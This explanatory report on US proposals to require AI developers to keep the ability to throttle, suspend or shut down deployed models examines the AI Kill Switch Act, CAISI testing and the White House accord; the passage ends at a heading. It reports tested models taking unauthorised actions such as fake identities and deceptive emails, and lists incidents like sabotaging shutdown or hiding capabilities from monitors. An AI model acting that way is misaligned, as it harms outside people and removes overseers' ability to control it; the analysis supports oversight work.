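# Requiring AI developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down deployed models

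## What it means to stop an AI model that is running

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and offer them to the public as online services. Other firms build these services into their own products, and many customers now run them as agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps and operate other software. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault after release may want to slow the model, take it away from some users or stop it altogether. A developer has shutdown capability if it maintains the technical and organisational ability to do these things. Newspapers and members of Congress usually call this a "kill switch".

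US federal law does not require AI developers to keep a way of intervening in a model or switching it off, though many of the leading companies let government agencies examine models before release, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The BBC was reporting on the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would create this requirement. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and its Democratic sponsor was pressing for passage before the Congress ended in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In early December the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a final AI law should contain. The AI accord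 that the heads of the large companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

Developers routinely block accounts and reverse faulty updates, so they already have some ability to stop the models they run. The law does not require them to keep that ability working everywhere a model runs, or set a standard for how fast it must work. How much developers would have to do to meet such a requirement depends on where the model is physically running when someone uses it.

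### From the app to the weights

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights. The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into memory and calculates with them, a process called inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of rounds of calculation. Stopping a model means stopping those calculations or preventing people from requesting them.

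Suppose an accountant asks the assistant in her bookkeeping software a question. The software sends the question over the internet to the developer's API (application programming interface), through which other programs reach the model, along with a key that identifies the bookkeeping company's account. The developer's system checks that the key is valid, that the account may use this model and that the account has not used up its allowance. A router then picks a group of servers that hold the model's weights and sends them the question. The servers run inference and return the answer by the same route. If the assistant is an agent, the software may act on the answer, for instance by paying an invoice, and then send the result back to the model with a request for the next step. An agent that works for an hour can make this round trip hundreds of times, and each trip is a chance to stop it.

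Switching off a single machine would not stop a widely used model such as Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on faults in its Claude models, the company serves Claude to millions of users through its own API and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. Each model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it across tens of chips or more.

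An incident in the report also shows that a change in how requests are routed can alter what a large share of users receive, without any change to the model's weights. In August 2025 a bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing that sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour two days later the bug affected 16% of the model's requests. The bug made answers worse but did not block them.

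### Throttle, suspend, shut down

Throttling a model means limiting who can use it, how much or how fast, without stopping it. The developer can accept fewer requests from each account or run the model on fewer chips. The accountant's assistant then becomes slow, or rejects her requests at busy times.

Suspending a model means temporarily stopping access to it, for anything from a single account to all users, while keeping the means to restore access ready. The developer's systems refuse requests before they reach the model, whose weights may well stay loaded on the servers.

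Shutting down a model means ending all inference on the systems that the developer or its hosting partners control, including inference for the developer's own staff. It does not mean deleting the model, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the records of what the system had been doing.

The bill lists stopping inference on the servers and terminating user access as separate required abilities, a distinction that the phrase "kill switch" can easily obscure. Throttling is not on that list, although the BBC described the bill as requiring companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". It is instead among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when writing the detailed rules, along with disabling one capability of a model and moving customers to an earlier version.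 All of these actions are deployment corrections, meaning changes that a developer makes to a released model's availability or abilities in response to a risk.

Options short of a full shutdown matter because other people come to depend on a model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* lists, as one obstacle, that a shutdown could disrupt critical services built on the technology. A company that can only shut a model down completely will probably hesitate to do so on uncertain evidence. Limiting new requests or blocking a handful of accounts does much less harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

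None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done, such as paying an invoice, copying files or installing a program on somebody else's computer. The software around the agent may also switch to another company's model and continue. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security firm Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. That seems right for a switch that stops all AI at once, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring one developer to be able to stop one model on servers it can reach, which is all that a shutdown capability involves.

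### Whose servers hold the weights

The phrase "servers it can reach" covers quite different arrangements. In the simplest, the developer runs its own service and controls the entry point, the router and the inference software. It can act at any of these points without anyone else's permission.

Stopping a model is more complicated when it is also offered through a hosting partner, a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers for its own customers, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Those customers have accounts with Amazon and send their requests through Amazon's platform, so a block at Anthropic's own API would not by itself affect them. Either the developer or the cloud company has to act on the partner's platform as well, depending on how they have divided the work.

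The 2025 faults give some idea of the delay this can add. Anthropic deployed its correction to the routing bug on 4 September, and completed the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September. A model offered on three platforms is, in practice, several installations that have to be changed one by one. Faults can also differ between platforms, as when a misconfiguration in late August corrupted answers on Anthropic's own service but not on the partner platforms. The rollout dates do not measure how fast Anthropic could stop a model in an emergency, since engineers have good reason to spread a repair slowly and test it as they go.

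Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer. The developer can close its own service and remove the file from its website, but neither step affects copies that others have already downloaded. The definition of shutting down above therefore covers only systems that the developer or its hosting partners control. A wider definition would require developers of open-weight models to stop copies they have no way to stop.

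*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern inference, the stage at which a trained model runs. Ansari argues that rules triggered by computing power count only the computing power used in training and don't cover what happens when the model runs. The developer who trains a model is often not the deployer who serves it, and neither of them is the user. Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial production, but that they are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a state that deploys a model and wants to evade control.

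Fine-tuning, a further round of training that alters the weights, can also remove safeguards inside the model, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Controls outside the model can survive it. A platform can still block an account however someone has altered the weights, as long as the platform's owner wants to. The count of fifteen is tentative because it rests mostly on one author's ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The count also describes large commercial providers, and the situation is worse for downloaded weights.

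### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

Voluntary testing and a mandatory kill switch differ both in whether the law compels the company and in whether the measure applies before or after release. Debates about AI policy in Washington often present them as two ends of one scale, but these two features can combine in any of four ways, and there is an example of each.

The most familiar measures are voluntary ones taken before a model is released. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also provide for assessment after deployment, so even these voluntary measures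 are not limited to the period before release.

Compulsory review before release exists only as a proposal. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline the invitation. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days, extendable by another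 30, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

A company may correct a released model without being ordered to, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it reversed faulty changes to Claude. It reversed one of them on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. The government may also compel a company to act. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

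| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements | Anthropic reverses faulty changes to Claude, September 2025 |
| **Mandatory** | The American AI Security Act would require a National Security Agency review (proposed, not law) | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a model, 2026 |

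A change in one dimension of the table doesn't affect the other. For example, if Congress made CAISI's tests compulsory, a released model would still be as hard to stop as it is now.

The bottom right cell also covers two different requirements. The order to Anthropic required the company to use an ability it happened to have. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a standing duty to build and maintain that ability, since an order to stop achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

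### Four questions to ask of every case

Any arrangement for stopping a model, whether a company's own policy, a statute or a one-off order, has to answer four questions:

1. Who has the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the model?
2. Who may order them to use it?
3. What event permits the order?
4. How does anyone check that the company carried it out?

The people who can stop a model are often not the people with the authority to stop it. In the accountant's case, the bookkeeping company can remove the assistant from its product, the developer can block the bookkeeping company, and her own employer can forbid the software. Each of them stops a different amount of activity, and none has an obvious right to command the others. IT Brew says it is also unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI inside business software. Congress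 has not decided which federal official should have this power either. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act, another pending House bill, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The same two bills differ on the triggering event. The first requires a finding that a "covered incident", defined by a list of serious events, has already occurred. The second requires a finding that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The second standard allows action before anything has gone wrong, but a forecast is harder to prove than a past event and gives the company much more to dispute. Under either bill, somebody has to notice the problem, which can take weeks. The first of the 2025 Claude bugs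 appeared on 5 August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month. Its engineers had trouble finding the cause partly because the company's privacy rules limited which conversations they could read.

A full shutdown is the hardest measure to verify. Anyone with an account can test a suspension by sending a request and seeing whether it fails. But a failed request doesn't show that the servers have stopped, because the developer could cut off public access and keep running the model for its own staff. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would therefore require the Department of Homeland Security to verify compliance after the company confirms it, through an audit, an on-site inspection, the system's automatic operating records or some other forensic review. No such check could be complete for open weights, because nobody has a list of the computers that hold a copy.

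## Voluntary testing agreements between AI companies and US agencies

Government testing of commercial AI models in the United States became formal in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also suggest safety improvements and work with the companies on ways to test for and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding.

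In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. CAISI mentioned the renegotiation in that announcement but did not explain which terms had changed.

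NIST summarised the agreements in press releases that do not include their text. Any account of the companies' obligations to the government therefore relies on a few paragraphs of official description, and the full agreements may contain terms that would change that account.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop notes, so a commerce secretary could probably rename or redirect it again without new legislation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI's guidelines and standards would still be voluntary under the act.

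### What happens in a test

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model is trained to refuse certain requests, and it usually also has classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous material. These safeguards interfere with evaluators' measurements of what the model is able to do.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could break into a hospital's computer network. The public version may refuse to help, but that shows only how it responds to that particular request. A criminal might find another wording that works, or steal the weights and retrain the model until it stops refusing. By testing the model without its safeguards, evaluators can measure the skill that such a person would get. A high score describes something close to the worst case, so evaluators also have to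 attack the safeguards to find out whether the public version is dangerous.

Testing a model in this state is itself risky. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key classifiers to test their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier. Testers therefore also need a way to stop a model while they are testing it.

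Evaluators from across the US government may take part in testing alongside CAISI. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to address national security concerns. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. For example, an evaluator may have to compare a model's advice on a chemical weapon with classified information to judge whether the advice is accurate.

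The findings go to the developer as feedback and to officials, who want to know what the models can do and how the United States compares with its competitors. In 2024 the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on its feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither announcement commits the government to publishing results.

In May 2026, CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, which shows that the programme works in practice and that developers hand over models before launch. The count is much less useful as a measure of safety. It includes evaluations from before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by company, model or type of risk, so it could cover 40 models or several rounds on a much smaller number. NIST also did not say how many evaluations found a serious problem, or how many led a developer to change or delay a release.

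### After a bad result

If CAISI discovered two weeks before a launch that a model could write working attacks on the software that controls water plants, its evaluators would tell the developer and presumably the agencies that protect water systems. The developer could delay the launch, retrain the model, add a classifier, limit the release to a few customers or launch as planned, which nothing in the published terms forbids. In 2024 NIST described the follow-up as feedback on "potential safety improvements", and in 2026 it wrote of "voluntary product improvements". Neither description includes a pass mark, a duty to delay or a penalty.

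The developer would still have good reasons to heed a warning from CAISI. If it released the model and the predicted attack happened, the warning would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit, and the government might stop buying from it. But the developer weighs these risks itself, and a company racing a rival to release may well weigh them differently from CAISI.

As NIST describes it, the provision for assessment after release only allows CAISI to examine running models, not to control them. If the evaluators found the water-plant problem a month after launch, they would be in the same position as before, except that the model would now have users. Only the developer and its hosting partners would have the technical means to stop the model. CAISI could not order them to act, and no test result would oblige them to. If the company decided to make a correction, CAISI could perhaps help check it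 by repeating the attack to see whether it still worked.

Because other agencies take part in the tests, a bad result could also reach officials who do have legal powers. They might use it as evidence for an order under another law, but the authority for that order would come from that law and not from the testing agreement.

Even with better access, CAISI would miss some faults that appear only after release. Evaluators test a model in particular ways over a few weeks. Customers later connect it to tools and data that nobody tested it with, and give it jobs that run for hours.

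### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 created another way for the government to see models early, with different agencies in charge. President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to set it up. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. A May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

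The order is mainly about hacking. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Skill in chemistry or biology would not bring a model under the order, whereas the CAISI agreements cover national security risks more generally.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government 30 days of access and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the text in the Federal Register, public release may come much later than the end of the 30 days, although news reports often describe them as the last 30 days before release.

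Anthropic was already releasing a model in stages like this. It had given Mythos to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and on the day of the order it announced it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). A staged release makes a later withdrawal easier because the developer knows who has the model and has fewer customers to cut off.

BGR reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. Trump cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

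The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under this part of the order. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department issued its directive on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same month as the order. Congress could still make review compulsory.

The order has no provision for stopping a deployed model. The closest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A prosecution might stop one criminal months later, but the model would keep running.

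### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August the administration discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

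The framework's contents are known only from people familiar with the discussions and from press reports, which Nolan collected two days later. It apparently covers state-of-the-art closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies then review it.

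The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can recall published weights. Nolan points out that it would miss the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. A voluntary American review could hardly have reached those anyway, but the gap also applies to American developers, some of whom do not know whether they could submit a model.

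Axios reported one term that would restrict the use of a model. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit their own employees' access to it. This would amount to throttling an unreleased model. Developers often use new models internally for some time before launch, which earlier proposals for regulating AI often overlooked. The restriction would apply only to companies that had agreed to take part, and only during the review.

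The White House had not published the framework by 10 September and appears not to have done so since. According to CBS News, neither the companies nor the administration has to release the results of a review or reveal whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". A coalition of groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. There may be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. There seems to be less reason to withhold which models qualify, how long a review lasts and what happens at the end of it.

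### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page, and unlike the framework it is public. It concerns what companies do inside their own organisations, and its signers agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company would have:

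1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems;
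3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

None of the four layers requires a company to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a model. The closest commitment in the accord is the repeated promise that companies will see that issues are "remediated". Suspending a running model is sometimes the only quick remedy for a dangerous fault, so a company that took the promise seriously would want to be able to do it. But the company decides what counts as an issue or a remedy. It could detect a serious fault within minutes and then find that it had no tested way to withdraw the model from a hosting partner's servers, without breaking any specific commitment in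 the accord.

An external auditor might not notice that a company lacks an emergency shutdown. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, so it can test a shutdown only if the company lists one among its controls. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so one company's audit may be much more demanding than another's.

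The signatories could still add a requirement to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down deployed models. They promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and in December they and the administration set target dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each should aim to have had a board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A sensible minimum standard would require a rehearsed procedure for suspending a model, but none of the announced milestones includes one.

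Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the six signatories. Amazon is one of Claude's hosting partners, and Anthropic might need its help to stop the model there. Even a strict reading of Anthropic's commitments would not bind Amazon. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not made the accord's promises about internal controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. It may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and if a company publicly promised audits and never carried them out, that could be evidence in such an investigation. The same approach would not work for shutdown capability, because the companies have not promised to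 have it.

### Should testing stay voluntary?

The most practical argument for voluntary testing is that it already exists. CAISI and its predecessor started work under memoranda that required no act of Congress, while an earlier Senate bill for compulsory testing has not become law. That bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have had the Department of Energy test models above a computing-power threshold and imposed steep daily fines on developers who did not take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A statute also takes years to amend, whereas CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements within two years of signing them. NIST says the agreements were deliberately drafted to allow this flexibility.

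Supporters can also argue that voluntary testing makes it easier for developers to trust the evaluators. Developers give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which are among their most valuable and dangerous assets. If a bad score could block a launch, a developer would have a reason to provide only the access the law required and to dispute the findings. Under the present arrangement, it can treat the evaluators as free expert help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, and Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step. Their approval is weak evidence that the system works, though, since companies usually prefer voluntary rules to binding ones.

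The government's classified knowledge is a good reason for it to evaluate models itself, whether testing is voluntary or compulsory. NSA experts could examine a model in the same secure room if the law required the developer to provide it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, uses the need for government evaluators to argue for compulsory testing. He accepts that private testing organisations can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

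A company can decline voluntary testing. It can also submit one model and not the next, or submit a model so late that acting on a serious finding would be expensive. Participation in the White House reviews is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The leading companies may all be submitting every important model, but a voluntary system is most likely to fail with a developer that is short of money, behind its rivals or hostile to the government. A good record among the current leaders is little evidence of how such a developer would behave.

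Companies that refuse to take part may be at a disadvantage even if they face no penalty. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that these companies could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. Such incentives work best on companies that want to sell to the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to this kind of pressure. He told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. If he is right, companies face something like a compulsory review without the published criteria and the right of appeal that a law could provide.

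According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Its signers have therefore not ruled out legislation, and the remaining disagreement is largely about when to legislate and what to require.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would replace the June order's invitation with a requirement. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, and developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a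 wider range of dangers than the June order covers.

The bill's general duty to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release goes well beyond the CAISI agreements, under which a developer can ignore the feedback. According to MeriTalk, the developer may release the model if officials do not complete the review within the prescribed time. If the NSA were understaffed, developers could therefore release models without a completed review, so the strength of the requirement would depend on how many qualified reviewers the agency could find.

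The published accounts of the bill describe no power to suspend or shut down a model after release. Gottheimer presents the bill as a check on deployment, and told New Jersey 101.5, in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that it "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The NSA might be able to recommend, for instance, that before launch a developer have a tested way to suspend the model, and the developer would generally have to comply. But the NSA would have to think of this in each case, and the regulations would have to define a recommendation broadly enough to include it. It would also remain unclear who could later order the developer to suspend the model.

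The bill provides for review of a released model only when the developer wants to deploy it again after a "substantial modification". That review could delay the new version while the old one continued to run. If a developer retrained a model to remove a dangerous fault, the repaired version might count as substantially modified and need up to 60 days of review. The developer would then need to be able to suspend the faulty version during the review, or at least move customers to an earlier one. The regulations could exempt urgent repairs, and they probably should.

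According to these accounts, a developer that had carried out every recommendation would not have to submit the model again until it substantially changed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, addresses that later period and would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

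## The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, so in practice that agency would write the rules and investigate violations.

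The draft of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, and the file also contains the date 25 June. Both dates precede OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which news reports usually give as the reason for the bill. The Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models earlier in June, and this may have been the original motive. The sponsors cite both the restriction and the disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), published the day the bill was introduced, describes the same thresholds, triggers and penalties as the draft.

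### Who would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives draft applies the duty only to companies that meet three tests. The company must operate a "covered technology" or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. Organisations that run or share a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

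The first test is about operating a model, so it can apply to companies that did not train one. Amazon could be a covered entity if it earned $500 million a year from selling access to Claude. Amazon and Anthropic would then both have to be able to stop the model on Bedrock. A hosting partner that earned less would have no such duty, so the developer would have to secure its cooperation by contract.

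The revenue test may exempt new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if "such technology" means the individual model, its developer would have no duty towards it until 2028, when a newer model may have replaced it. This exemption would not arise if the phrase means all of a company's large models together. The sponsors presumably intended that second reading. CISA could adopt it by rule, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

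When making those updates, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI's abilities in national security, and how a developer releases its weights. The current wording probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, because a download does not seem to be a hosted service.

### What $100 million of computing buys

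The threshold is an amount of money, so the quantity of computing it represents changes with the price. Suppose the Secretary sets the prevailing price at $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Actual offers vary a good deal with the provider and the length of the contract. At that price:

- $100 million rents 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 83 days.
- An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second at the precision commonly used in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.
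- Forty million chip-hours therefore yield about 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

Changing only the price gives these thresholds:

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 20 million | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| $2.50 | 40 million | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| $1.25 | 80 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Doubling the work a chip does for the same rent would have the same effect as halving the price. The FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, instead sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On the assumptions above, the two thresholds are equal at a price of $1.44 an hour. At higher prices, the AI Kill Switch Act covers smaller training runs than the FRONTIER Act does, and at lower prices it covers only larger ones.

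Falling prices could also release existing models from the duty. If a company trains a model with $150 million of computing power and the price then halves, the same computing power would cost $75 million, and the model would drop below the threshold though it is just as capable. The draft does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, or whether failed runs and preliminary experiments count towards the total. CISA could answer both questions in its annual update, and would probably need to do so in the first one.

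### Four required abilities and a longer list to consider

Within 90 days of enactment, and every year afterwards, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference of the technology;
2. terminate users' access to it;
3. suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risking a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service;
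4. shut the technology down.

The third ability is the most precise. A "use pattern" could be a type of request, such as scanning hospital networks for weaknesses, that comes from hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts, so a company would need to be able to block the behaviour as well as the customer. The draft does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The rules would have to specify, for instance, whether a company must also be able to stop its own employees from using the model.

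The Secretary must consider a second list of measures when writing the rules but need not require them. They include throttling a model's speed, user access or computing power; disabling one of its capabilities; and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls these measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

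The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), blurs the two lists by counting throttling among the required abilities. The emergency power lets the Secretary order any proportionate action, which could include throttling. But if the rules don't require a company to build a way to throttle, it might be unable to carry out the order, and the Secretary would have to choose between suspending individual accounts and cutting off everyone. CISA could prevent this by making the graduated measures compulsory in its first rules.

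Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down models. The binding rules would be due 90 days earlier, so companies might have to design their controls before seeing the government's advice on how to build them.

### What counts as a covered incident

The emergency power depends on a finding that a covered incident has occurred. Any of four events qualifies, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

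- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

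Only the second event requires any harm. Although the bill says an incident "has occurred", the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt if a model hid its actions from a monitoring program. A dangerous ability is not a covered incident, however serious it is. If researchers found a way round a model's safeguards and nobody had yet used it to cause damage on the scale the second event requires, the finding alone would not let the Secretary issue an order. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions credible risk only in the framework that the Secretary must consider, not as a ground for an emergency order.

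The loss-of-control definition is very broad. It lists serious examples, such as a model obtaining its own weights without permission, but the word "including" means they do not limit the general phrase. If the accountant's assistant is supposed to flag overdue invoices but starts paying them to clear the list, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and on a literal reading its developer would have to report the event to the department. A busy developer might have to file such reports every day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the bill covers. The posted draft, however, gives the Secretary express authority to redefine only the companies and the technology, so Congress would probably have to narrow the definition of incidents itself.

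The exclusion of structured testing raises doubts about whether the bill would apply to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation.

### From report to appeal

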